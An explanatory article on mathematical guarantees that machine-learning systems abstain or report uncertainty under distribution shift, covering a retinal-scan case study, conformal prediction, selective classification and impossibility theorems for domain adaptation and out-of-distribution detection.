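# Can machine-learning systems be guaranteed to admit what they do not know when conditions change?

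## What would it mean to guarantee honesty about ignorance?

A machine-learning system learns a rule from examples and applies it to new cases. Its developers can measure how often the rule is right on cases that resemble the examples, but usually not on cases of a different kind, and most systems answer those cases anyway. Researchers in statistics, learning theory and AI safety have therefore looked for mathematical theorems guaranteeing that a system will decline to answer or report the right amount of uncertainty when its cases change. Such a theorem has the form "if the world meets these conditions, the system errs without warning at most this often", and its usefulness depends on both the conditions and the limit on errors.

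A medical system shows the problem. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes software that reads three-dimensional retinal scans at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and suggests one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. One neural network turns the scan into a map of tissue types, and another turns the map into a referral. On 997 patients scanned with the type of machine used in training, the software chose the wrong referral 5.5% of the time, about as often as the two best of eight human experts. On 116 patients scanned with another vendor's machine at the same hospital, the error rate was 46.6%. The mapping network had treated the unfamiliar look of the tissue as extra retinal layers. After the researchers retrained that network with 152 additional scans from the second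 type of machine, the error rate on such scans fell to 3.4%.

The software ran five copies of the mapping network, and on the new scans their maps differed strongly. Despite this warning sign, the software still produced a referral for every patient. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that such disagreement could be used for automated quality control. That would be sensible, but it would not be a guarantee. Rudner and Toner (2024) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that several networks can give the same wrong answer, and that nobody can verify in advance that they will disagree on a given input.

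New equipment does not always do such damage. The networks in *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms* were trained on 25,728 cross-sectional images of the retina and performed well on a scanner type absent from their training data. If they had been required to abstain on every unfamiliar machine, they would not have produced those good results.

### What can change

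Developers usually divide their examples into training data to fit the rule, a tuning set to settle design choices, and a test set held back to estimate the error rate. Many methods with guarantees also need calibration data, which are further examples kept out of training. Developers compare the system's scores on these examples with the correct answers to set a threshold. Deployment data are the cases the system meets in use, and their correct answers may arrive late or never. In the retinal study, they came from clinical records written after the first visit. Some guarantees depend entirely on label feedback, which means receiving the correct answer after the system has predicted or abstained.

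A test set predicts performance in deployment only if it resembles the data encountered there. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* observes that developers of chest X-ray software often draw the training and test sets from the same population, so the published error rate describes performance at the hospital that supplied the data.

Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of the training or calibration data and that of the cases met in use. The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ is $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. Under covariate shift, only $P(x)$ changes, so the inputs differ in frequency or kind but the rule linking input to answer stays the same. The new scanner is roughly an example, since a retina that needed urgent referral still needs it however the machine renders the image. Under concept shift, $P(y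 \mid x)$ changes. For example, if a new treatment made early intervention worthwhile for some condition, the correct referral for the same scan would change.

Real shifts often mix the two. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from different hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Some X-rays are ambiguous, and the same ambiguous shadow is more likely to be pneumonia at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. The researchers plotted the observed frequency of pneumonia against the probability the network gave, where a slope of 1 means that the two rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and applied to NIH patients, and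 10.4 for the network trained at the NIH and applied to Mount Sinai patients.

Shifts also differ in pace and origin. Scanner components age and patient populations change over years, causing gradual drift, while spammers study a filter and rewrite their messages to get past it. A theorem about adversarial shifts has to hold for the worst case its conditions permit, because the adversary will look for that case.

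The remaining condition is realizability, the assumption that the true rule is in the learner's hypothesis class. This class is the set of rules the learner considers possible, such as all linear rules or all the functions that a given neural network can compute. If the true rule isn't in the set, the learner can eliminate every rule but one and still end up with a wrong rule. Even when realizability holds, several rules may fit the data. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital system from a chest X-ray alone for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. In the pooled data from the two, ranking patients by hospital alone put a sick patient above a healthy one 86% of the time, so "look for signs of pneumonia" and "look for signs of Mount Sinai" were both successful rules. A network trained on the pooled data ranked such pairs correctly 93% of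 the time for new patients from the same two hospital systems, but only 82% of the time in Indiana, where the hospital clue was useless.

### How a system can express ignorance

The plainest way for a system to admit ignorance is to abstain, by saying "I don't know" or passing the case to someone else. A guarantee then bounds the error rate, either among all cases or among only those the system answers. A bound among answered cases is stronger because it implies the same bound among all cases, while a low error rate among all cases can hide a high one among answered cases. For example, a system that answers 2% of cases and gets half of those wrong errs on only 1% of all cases, yet anyone who relies on one of its answers has a 50% chance of getting a wrong one.

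A system can also return a prediction set, that is, a set of candidate answers such as "urgent or semi-urgent". The guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the set $C(x)$ contains the correct answer:

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the prediction set may leave out the true answer at most one time in twenty. Conformal prediction, the best-known way to build such sets, stays within that limit when the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely.

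Or the system can attach a probability to its answer. The usual requirement is calibration, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, write as

$$P\big(\hat y = y \mid \mathrm{conf}(x,\hat y) = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat y$ is the system's answer and conf its stated confidence. Of the answers given 80%, about 80% should be right. This is weaker than it sounds. In the retinal test set 252 of 997 patients needed urgent referral, so software that gave every patient a 25% chance of needing it would have been almost perfectly calibrated there and of no use to any doctor. Li and colleagues accordingly treat it as a separate question whether a system's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones.

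### On average, or every time

If Moorfields had moved a tenth of its patients to the new scanner without retraining the software, the error rates above would have given an overall rate of 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 46.6%, or about 9.6%. A guarantee of at most 10% errors on average would have held even though nearly half the patients on the new scanner got the wrong referral. A guarantee for each scanner, or for each possible scan, would rule this out but is much harder to get.

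An average over time can hide errors in the same way. A long-run error rate of 5% allows 500 errors in 10,000 patients, and all 500 may fall in the weeks after a change of equipment. That may be tolerable for a spam filter, but where one error can do lasting harm, a long-run guarantee is of little help, and we need a bound that holds at each moment.

Guarantees also differ in the range of distributions they cover. An error rate of at most 5% might be guaranteed only under the distribution that produced the calibration data, or under every distribution in a given class. Only the second kind of guarantee can cover a shift that nobody has yet observed, and statisticians reserve the word "honest" for guarantees of this kind.

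### Three senses of "honest"

The statistical usage goes back at least to Li (1989), in *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression*. A confidence set resembles a prediction set, except that it should contain an unknown feature of the world, $\theta$, where a prediction set should contain the answer to a single case. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive nonparametric confidence sets*, call a set $\hat C_n$ computed from $n$ observations honest if

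$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{\theta\in\Theta} P_\theta\big(\theta\in\hat C_n\big) \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

where $\Theta$ contains every $\theta$ deemed possible. The important symbol is the inner "inf", which picks out the least favourable world at each sample size. *Honest Confidence Sets in Nonparametric IV Regression and Other Ill-Posed Models* (2016) explains what goes wrong without it. An honest set has a sample size that is large enough whatever the truth may be. For a "dishonest" one, a large enough sample exists in each world, but its size depends on the unknown truth, so the statistician cannot tell whether the sample at hand will do.

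Honesty in this sense requires wider regions. Li showed that in his setting the size of an honest region cannot shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes at least sixteen times as many observations, compared with four times at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$. Some estimators do much better than this when the truth happens to be simple, but, as Robins and van der Vaart explain, the statistician cannot tell how close they have come to it. Genovese and Wasserman, in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, show that, except under very restrictive assumptions, bands around an unknown curve cannot both become narrow when the curve is easy to estimate and remain honest when it is hard. *Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression without Design Smoothness* (2026) adds that if errors count equally everywhere, the data must cover every region of the input space to some degree. This condition bears directly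 on shift, as in the case of the retinal software, which had no data from the second scanner.

Calibration, by contrast, requires stated probabilities to match actual frequencies, and it can disappear when conditions change, as it did between Mount Sinai and the NIH.

Candour, the everyday sense of honesty, means reporting the uncertainty that the system in fact has. For language models, Li, Yang and colleagues distinguish self-knowledge, the ability to recognise what the model knows and does not know, from self-expression, the ability to express its knowledge faithfully. A candid system can still be badly wrong if every internal signal points to the same false answer, so candour alone does not protect anyone from a shift that leaves no trace inside the system. A system can also have good internal signals and lack candour, for example if it refers a case from the new scanner without mentioning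 its five conflicting tissue maps. Most of the theorems concern coverage, error rates or calibration, and proving one of those does not prove candour.

### The system that always abstains

One design satisfies every bound on errors, under any shift and against any adversary: a system that always says "I don't know". Prediction sets have an equivalent, since the set of all four referrals contains the right one in every case. A guarantee about errors alone is thus trivially available, and a useful one must also limit false abstention, which is abstaining on a familiar case that the system should have been able to answer. With $P$ for the familiar distribution and $Q$ for the one met in use, a simple version asks for both

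$$Q(\text{answers and is wrong}) \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{abstains}) \le \delta .$$

A system that always abstains fails the condition on $P$. The original retinal software, which never abstained, meets that condition perfectly but fails the condition on $Q$ once $Q$ includes the new scanner.

The limit $\delta$ should not always be close to zero, because some familiar cases are hard. The eight experts in the retinal study agreed on only 63.5% of cases, even when they had all the information. To decide which abstentions count as false, someone must judge what the system could have known. The same difficulty arises in tests of language models. Li, Yang and colleagues want refusal rates to be high on unknown questions and low on known ones, so someone must first sort the questions into these groups. One benchmark does this by sampling several answers from the model and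 counting the question as known if enough of them are right.

We can judge any proposed guarantee by which changes in conditions it covers, what feedback it requires, exactly what it ensures, and how much needless abstention it causes.

### The question in AI safety

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the problem as a research topic in AI safety. It called the problem "inductive ambiguity identification", a name taken from Soares and Fallenstein. The paper illustrates it with an old story, which it calls a parable, about an army network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. (The X-ray networks that could recognise a hospital are a better-documented case.) Taylor and colleagues want a system that recognises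 that its examples include no Soviet tank under cloud and asks about it, but they limit false abstention by requiring "querying the user only when necessary".

Their standard for errors is strict. They require that "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes," so 95% coverage is not enough. They also object that most existing results on learners that choose which questions to ask assume either a very simple hypothesis class or deployment cases drawn independently from a distribution available during training. "Knows what it knows" learning, in which the system answers only when all its surviving hypotheses agree, came closest to what they wanted, but it requires realizability.

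The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since asked a narrower question in its *Learning Theory* agenda. The question concerns scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge for themselves. AISI asks whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available result. A bound on regret serves the same purpose as a limit on false abstention, since a method that always abstained would forgo all the benefit of answering. AISI also notes that the usual regret bounds are averages, which still allow single errors, and it asks for bounds that hold even with irreversible mistakes and a true environment outside the hypothesis class. It says it knows of no prior work on either question.

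## What can be guaranteed while conditions stay the same?

If new cases come from the same source as the calibration data, developers can guarantee coverage for any model, however poor, and for any distribution. The usual method is split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The proof of its guarantee is short and assumes only exchangeability, which is the assumption that a shift breaks.

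### Split conformal prediction

The developers train a model and choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when the answer $y$ fits the input $x$ badly. If the retinal software gave each of its four referrals a probability, the score could be one minus that probability. The developers then compute the score of each of $n$ calibration examples with its correct answer, which gives $S_1,\dots,S_n$. These examples are kept out of training because a model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, which would make their scores misleadingly low.

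For a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\}.$$

With $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is $100\times 0.9=90$, so the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every referral to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. A scan with probabilities of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5% gets a set of two referrals, a clear scan with 97% on one referral gets a set of one, and a scan with 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% gets all four.

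To see why coverage is at least 90%, we add the new patient's score, computed with the true referral, to the list. The clinic cannot compute this score because the true referral is unknown, but the proof uses only its rank. For simplicity, we assume that no two scores are equal.

1. The set contains the true referral exactly when the new score $S_{n+1}$ is at most $\hat q$.
2. That happens exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. This is a fact about sorted lists and involves no probability.
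3. Under exchangeability every ordering of the $n+1$ cases is equally likely, so $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$.
4. The probability of coverage is therefore $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. In the example it is exactly 90/100.

If no two scores are equal, the coverage exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most $1/(n+1)$. Equal scores can only raise the coverage. The prediction sets can still be large. A bad model gives high scores to correct answers, which raises the threshold and lets in more wrong answers. Having very few calibration examples also makes the sets larger. With eight examples and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the set must include every possible answer.

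Exchangeability is a little weaker than independence. If someone shuffles 100 patient records, calibrates on the first 99 and treats the last as the new case, the guarantee holds even though the records were not drawn independently. The guarantee requires no further labels after calibration.

### How much luck is left in the calibration set

The 90% is an average over two draws, that of the calibration set and that of the new patient. A hospital calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of patients, so its own long-run coverage may be higher or lower. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability is not enough here), Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this coverage follows a Beta distribution, in our example Beta(90, 10). Its mean is $1-\alpha$ and its variance is

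$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}=\frac{0.09}{101},$$

which gives a standard deviation of about 0.03. Coverage of 87% or 93% would be unremarkable, and about 6% of calibration sets would give less than 85%. With 9,999 examples the standard deviation falls to 0.003.

A hospital that wants more assurance can take the 95th of the 99 scores as its threshold instead of the 90th. The chance of coverage below 90% is then only about 2.5%, but everyone's sets are larger.

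### A threshold for saying "I don't know"

Many users want one answer or none. The theory of when to abstain goes back to the 1950s, when C. K. Chow worked out the best trade-off between errors and abstentions for a system that knows the relevant probabilities. Such a system should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. If a wrong referral is ten times as bad as passing the patient to a doctor, the threshold is 10%.

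A neural network's stated probabilities may be wrong, so Chow's rule gives no guarantee when applied to them directly. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the network's confidence only to rank cases, and used labelled examples to find out how far down the ranking it was safe to answer. Suppose the network answers $m$ of the labelled examples at some threshold and gets $e$ of them wrong. The upper bound $b$ on its true error rate among answered cases is the solution of

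$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{m}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta .$$

The bound $b$ is the error rate at which $e$ or fewer errors would occur with probability only $\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 3% even when the system makes no errors on 100 answered cases. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best would make it too likely that one looked good by chance. For $m$ labelled examples, the algorithm therefore uses a binary search of about $\log_2 m$ steps and divides $\delta$ among them. All the bounds it computes are correct with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the examples and the later cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

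They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was right 93.54% of the time when it classified every image. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with $\delta=0.001$.

| Permitted error among answered cases | Error on the check images | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
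| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

Cutting the error rate from about 6.5% to under 1% therefore meant abstaining on more than a fifth of the images, most of which the network would have classified correctly.

These bounds get looser as the system answers fewer cases, so a very cautious system is the hardest to certify. *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a 2026 paper on checking scientific claims, shows that for a threshold fixed in advance, the observed error rate on $m$ answered cases differs from the true one by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$.

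The short conformal proof does not carry over to abstention, because a higher threshold does not always lower the error rate. If a system answers 100 cases with 10 errors, and a stricter threshold removes 20 cases that were all correct, the error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, deals with this by measuring how stable the chosen threshold is. Let $K$ be the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one example is left out. For exchangeable data, his stability argument gives

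$$P(\text{answers and is wrong})\le \alpha\,P(\text{answers})+\frac{2\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

If confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, $K$ is small and the last term is close to zero. If the error rate stays near $\alpha$ over a long stretch of the ranking, one example can move the threshold far, so the guarantee weakens.

The quality of the ranking also determines how often a system can answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. An ideal system with the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy could answer 94.5% of images at a 1% error rate, while Geifman and El-Yaniv achieved 78.6%. Rabanser and Papernot attribute such gaps to ambiguous cases, models too weak to learn the best rule, poor ranking, small samples, and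 other causes, including imperfect training and distribution shift.

Rabanser and Papernot found that the common ways of recalibrating a network do little to help it choose when to abstain, because they rescale its confidence but hardly change how it ranks cases. If every 99% becomes 90% and every 90% becomes 75%, the stated probabilities may be much more accurate, but the system will still abstain on the same cases at any given answer rate. They got better rankings from methods that combine several models or use more of the network's internal features.

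A system with a certified error rate may still answer too rarely to be useful. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that earlier methods in this line certify the error rate without also certifying the answer rate, and proposes a certificate for both. The problem is manageable under a fixed distribution, since the same labelled sample can be used to estimate both rates.

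### Ninety per cent of whom?

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one. The prediction sets contain the right referral for 850 patients in the large group and 50 in the small one. Overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, exactly the promised 90%, but coverage in the small group is only 50%.

Statisticians call the overall figure marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require

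$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

at every input $x$, and so for every kind of patient.

For groups chosen in advance, an easy remedy is to compute a separate threshold from each group's own calibration scores, so that the rank argument applies within each group. Each group needs enough examples, at least nine for 90% coverage, and a group with none gets the set of all answers. If the developers of the retinal software had used such sets and had thought to group them by scanner type, the software would have returned all four referrals for patients scanned on the new machine, which amounts to "I don't know".

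It would be better to have coverage at every input, with no need to choose groups. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions. In the version given by Angelopoulos and colleagues, suppose a method has conditional coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ under every distribution. Then, whenever the data come from a distribution in which no single input has positive probability,

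$$P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ and every answer } y.$$

So every possible answer, right or wrong, is in the set with at least the guaranteed probability. With four possible referrals and $\alpha=0.1$, the set contains at least 3.6 of them on average. If the answer is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the interval has infinite expected length. A method that ignored the data and returned every answer 90% of the time and none the other 10% would do as well.

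The proof takes any input $x$ and any answer $y$, however absurd, and slightly alters the original distribution $P$. Under the altered distribution, a case comes from $P$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and is exactly $(x,y)$ with probability $\epsilon$. There $y$ is always the right answer at $x$, so the guarantee requires the method to include it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But if $\epsilon$ is tiny, a sample of $n$ examples will almost certainly contain none of the added cases. The method therefore behaves nearly the same under both distributions, and under $P$ it must include $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha-n\epsilon$. Letting $\epsilon$ go to zero gives the result.

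The theorem implies that a method that protects against every possible spike at an unseen input must give useless prediction sets, even when the real distribution is smooth and simple. Developers can avoid this by assuming that nearby inputs have similar answers, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered a more modest aim, such as 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to use sets that miss at most 0.5% of all patients, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 5%. They proved that, when no single input has positive probability, no method can do essentially better in expected length than this approach and simple randomised variants of it. Useful sets are possible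 if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. Other weaker aims face similar limits, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists impossibility results for estimating just the average or median answer at each input.

### When the small group becomes common

Now let the hospital keep its threshold while its intake changes, so that of the next 1,000 patients 900 belong to the small group and 100 to the large one. Nothing changes within either group. Coverage is still 50% in the small group and 850/900, or 94.4%, in the large one, but the overall figure becomes

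$$0.9\times 50\%+0.1\times 94.4\%\approx 54.4\%.$$

Steps 1 and 2 of the proof still hold, because they concern only the definition of the set and the sorting of a list. Step 3 fails because the calibration scores come mostly from the large group and the new score probably comes from the small one, so the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. With 99 calibration examples and equally likely ranks, the new score would be among the ten highest of the 100 scores 10% of the time. It is now among them 45.6% of the time, and each time the set misses the right referral.

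Separate thresholds for the two groups would have kept coverage at 90% after this change, because 90% coverage in each group gives 90% in any mixture of them. They would not guarantee coverage after a change within a group, because step 3 would then fail for that group too. Reweighted and robust versions of the method restore step 3 for limited kinds of change. Online versions don't need step 3 and instead adjust the threshold as the correct answers become known.

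## Why can no useful guarantee hold against every possible change?

A guarantee against every possible change would have to hold across worlds where the learner has the same data and only the right answers to new cases differ. No learner can answer well in all of them, so a strict limit on errors forces it to abstain on almost everything new.

### Two worlds that look the same

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, mention COVID-19, which left visible signs on many lung scans but could not appear in training data from before 2019. Suppose a hospital uses software trained on older scans to recommend either "admit" or "send home". In one possible world every patient with the new signs needs to be admitted, and in another they can all safely go home. The older scans and their right answers are the same in both worlds, as are the frequency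 and appearance of the new signs. The software therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds from any number of new scans unless someone supplies the right answers.

The software's behaviour depends only on its data and perhaps on random choices, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. On a new scan, let $a$ be the probability that it answers "admit" and $b$ the probability that it answers "send home". It answers with probability $p=a+b$ and otherwise abstains. Where every such patient needs a bed, it errs with probability $b$. Where they can all go home, it errs with probability $a$. The two error probabilities add up to $p$, so

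$$\max(a,b)\ \ge\ \frac{p}{2}.$$

If a guarantee limits the probability of a wrong answer on a new scan to $\varepsilon$ in both worlds, then $a\le\varepsilon$ and $b\le\varepsilon$, so $p\le 2\varepsilon$. With a limit of 5%, the software can answer at most 10% of the new scans. It can reach 10% by choosing its answers with a coin toss, but those answers would be useless. With $K$ possible answers and a world for each, the same addition gives $p\le K\varepsilon/(K-1)$, which is about 6.7% for four answers at the same 5% limit.

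A limit on errors among answered cases is even stricter. In one of the two worlds, at least half of the answers on new scans are wrong, so the software can meet a limit below 50% on those scans only by never answering them. A limit on the average over all patients is easier to meet, because a high error rate on a few new scans raises the average only slightly.

Prediction sets run into the same problem. Coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in both worlds means that the set leaves out "admit" with probability at most $\alpha$ and leaves out "send home" with probability at most $\alpha$. It therefore leaves out one or the other with probability at most $2\alpha$, and

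$$P\big(C(x)=\{\text{admit},\text{send home}\}\big)\ \ge\ 1-2\alpha .$$

To guarantee 90% coverage, the system must give at least 80% of new scans a set containing both possible answers, which rules out neither. The similar proof against conditional coverage relied on a spike too rare to appear in the sample, but here the problem would remain even with unlimited data.

Stating a probability does not avoid the problem either. All of the new patients need a bed in one world and none do in the other, so if the software gives them a 70% chance of needing one, it is off by 30 points in the first world and 70 in the second. An estimate of 50% is off by 50 points in both.

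### An unchanging rule is not enough

Both worlds are compatible with covariate shift, because in each one a fixed rule links scans to answers. The older scans contain no information about which answers that rule gives for the new signs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves theorems based on this observation for learners that receive labelled examples from a training distribution $P$ and unlabelled inputs from the distribution in use, $Q$. The learner must always answer, so $p=1$ and its errors in the two worlds add up to 1.

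Earlier work had found two conditions that together are enough for success. One is that some single rule in the hypothesis class $H$ works well on both distributions, so that

$$\lambda=\inf_{h\in H}\big[\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\big]$$

is small. The other is that the inputs look similar from the point of view of $H$. The distance $d$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set on which two rules in $H$ disagree. For every rule $h$ in the class, the error in use is then at most $\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\lambda+d$.

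Ben-David and colleagues proved that learners need both $\lambda$ and $d$ to be small, even under covariate shift. If only one is small, there are distributions for which every learner, however large its samples, has an error in use of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 for some labelling rule. When only $\lambda$ is small, the theorem assumes that, on some part of the input space, the sets where the rules in $H$ output 1 are nested and number more than two. When only $d$ is small, it assumes that the VC dimension of $H$ is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way.

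A numerical example shows how their construction for small $\lambda$ works. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each rule in $H$ answers 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The training inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, and their correct answers are 1 below 0.97, 0 from there to 0.99, and 1 again above that. The inputs in use all lie above 0.99, at points that never occur in training, and their correct answers are all 1 in one world and all 0 in the other. In the first world, the rule "always 1" is wrong on 2% of training cases and on none of the new ones. In the second, a cut-off at 0.97 is wrong on 1% of training cases and on none of the new ones. Each world therefore has a simple and nearly perfect rule, but the learner cannot tell which rule it is.

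The example also shows that a popular remedy, giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs, can be dangerous. Here the extra weight goes to the training cases above 0.99, so the learner chooses "always 1". That rule is right on every new case in the first world and wrong on every one in the second. A learner that ignores the new inputs chooses the cut-off at 0.97, because that rule makes fewer training errors, and gets the opposite result in each world.

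To make $d$ small, Ben-David and colleagues place the training inputs at the odd multiples of a tiny number and the new inputs at the even multiples. No interval contains many more points of one kind than of the other, so no pair of cut-off rules can separate the two sets well. The training answers are all 0. If the new answers are also all 0, $\lambda$ is zero, but if they are all 1, $\lambda$ is close to 1. Developers can estimate $d$ from unlabelled inputs, but they cannot estimate $\lambda$ that way, because the inputs are the same in both cases. They have to assume it is small based on what they know about the subject.

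It is reasonable to assume that similar inputs usually have the same answer, and this would exclude the odd-and-even example. It would not help with the lung scans, because there the new signs resemble nothing in the training data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, also found that even under strong assumptions (realizability and a small hypothesis class), the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, they found that most of those examples can be unlabelled.

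### Recognising the unfamiliar

If the software could recognise the new scans as new, it could abstain on them and answer the rest. This task is called out-of-distribution detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when a learner can learn to do this from labelled familiar examples alone. In use, the learner meets a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases in unknown proportions, and it must classify the familiar ones and flag the others. Detection counts as learnable over a collection of such mixtures if the learner's expected loss approaches that of the best rule available to it as the number of training examples grows, at a rate that holds for every mixture in the collection.

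If the collection contains all mixtures, detection is not learnable for any class with more than one way of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, because the two kinds of input can overlap. In the extreme case, unfamiliar cases look exactly like familiar ones, and the learner flags each case as unfamiliar with some probability $u$. The best policy is to flag nothing when 10% of cases are unfamiliar and everything when 90% are, which gives 10% errors either way. But the learner has seen only familiar examples, so its $u$ is the same in both situations. Its error rates are $0.9u+0.1(1-u)$ and $0.1u+0.9(1-u)$, which add up to 1, so in at least one situation it errs at least half the time.

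Fang and colleagues then assumed that familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- for every input, some rule in the class flags it;
- the rules, taken only as divisions into familiar and unfamiliar, have finite VC dimension;
- there is no limit on how many inputs a rule in the class can accept as familiar.

Suppose some rule accepts every input in a large finite set, and the familiar cases could come from any part of that set. The learner has no data on which of the remaining inputs will be the unfamiliar one, so it must accept the familiar part and flag everything else in the set. Because any part could be the familiar one, the class of rules must include one for essentially every way of dividing the set. A class of finite VC dimension cannot divide a large enough set in that many ways. Finite VC dimension keeps a class simple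 enough to make ordinary supervised learning possible, but that simplicity is a defect here.

For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition because each pixel has finitely many values, but this offers little practical reassurance. A learner can succeed by accepting only images it has already seen, and it would flag almost every new photograph of a familiar kind until its sample became astronomically large.

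Many detectors score each case and leave the threshold for calling a case unfamiliar to be chosen later. Researchers can judge such a score by how often it ranks a random familiar case above a random unfamiliar one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility theorems for this measure in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so postponing the choice of threshold does not remove the difficulty.

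Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that such results are too pessimistic because they require uniform learnability, meaning that one sample size must be enough in every case. In several settings, OOD detection becomes learnable if the required sample size can vary from case to case. This weakens the guarantee because developers cannot tell whether they have enough data, as with "dishonest" confidence sets.

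Fang and colleagues also show that, if inputs are bounded and only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when each familiar distribution has a single rule that comes as close as desired to the best performance on that distribution and on every unfamiliar distribution that may accompany it. These conditions restrict what can change, and they conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm".

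### Confidence far from the data

The impossibility theorems apply even to the best possible learner. Common neural networks have the further weakness that they can become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for classifiers built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

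Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, its score for every class is a linear function of the input. If one input feature grows without limit, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, and each score then changes at a constant rate. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the class whose score has the highest slope ends up with nearly all the probability. Suppose there are two classes and the difference between their scores equals the feature $t$. The network's confidence is 73% at $t=1$, 99.3% at $t=5$ and 99.995% at $t=10$, even if no training example had $t$ above 1.

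In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà extend the analysis to groups of networks and to four common measures of uncertainty, including the variance of the networks' predictions. They assume that in the final region every class score of every network changes with every feature. Each measure then settles at a fixed value as one feature grows, whereas a reliable warning would keep getting stronger. For a single network, that value is full confidence, provided no two class scores have the same slope. For a group, it may be a high level of uncertainty if the networks settle on different classes. Disagreement can therefore still reveal an unfamiliar case, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

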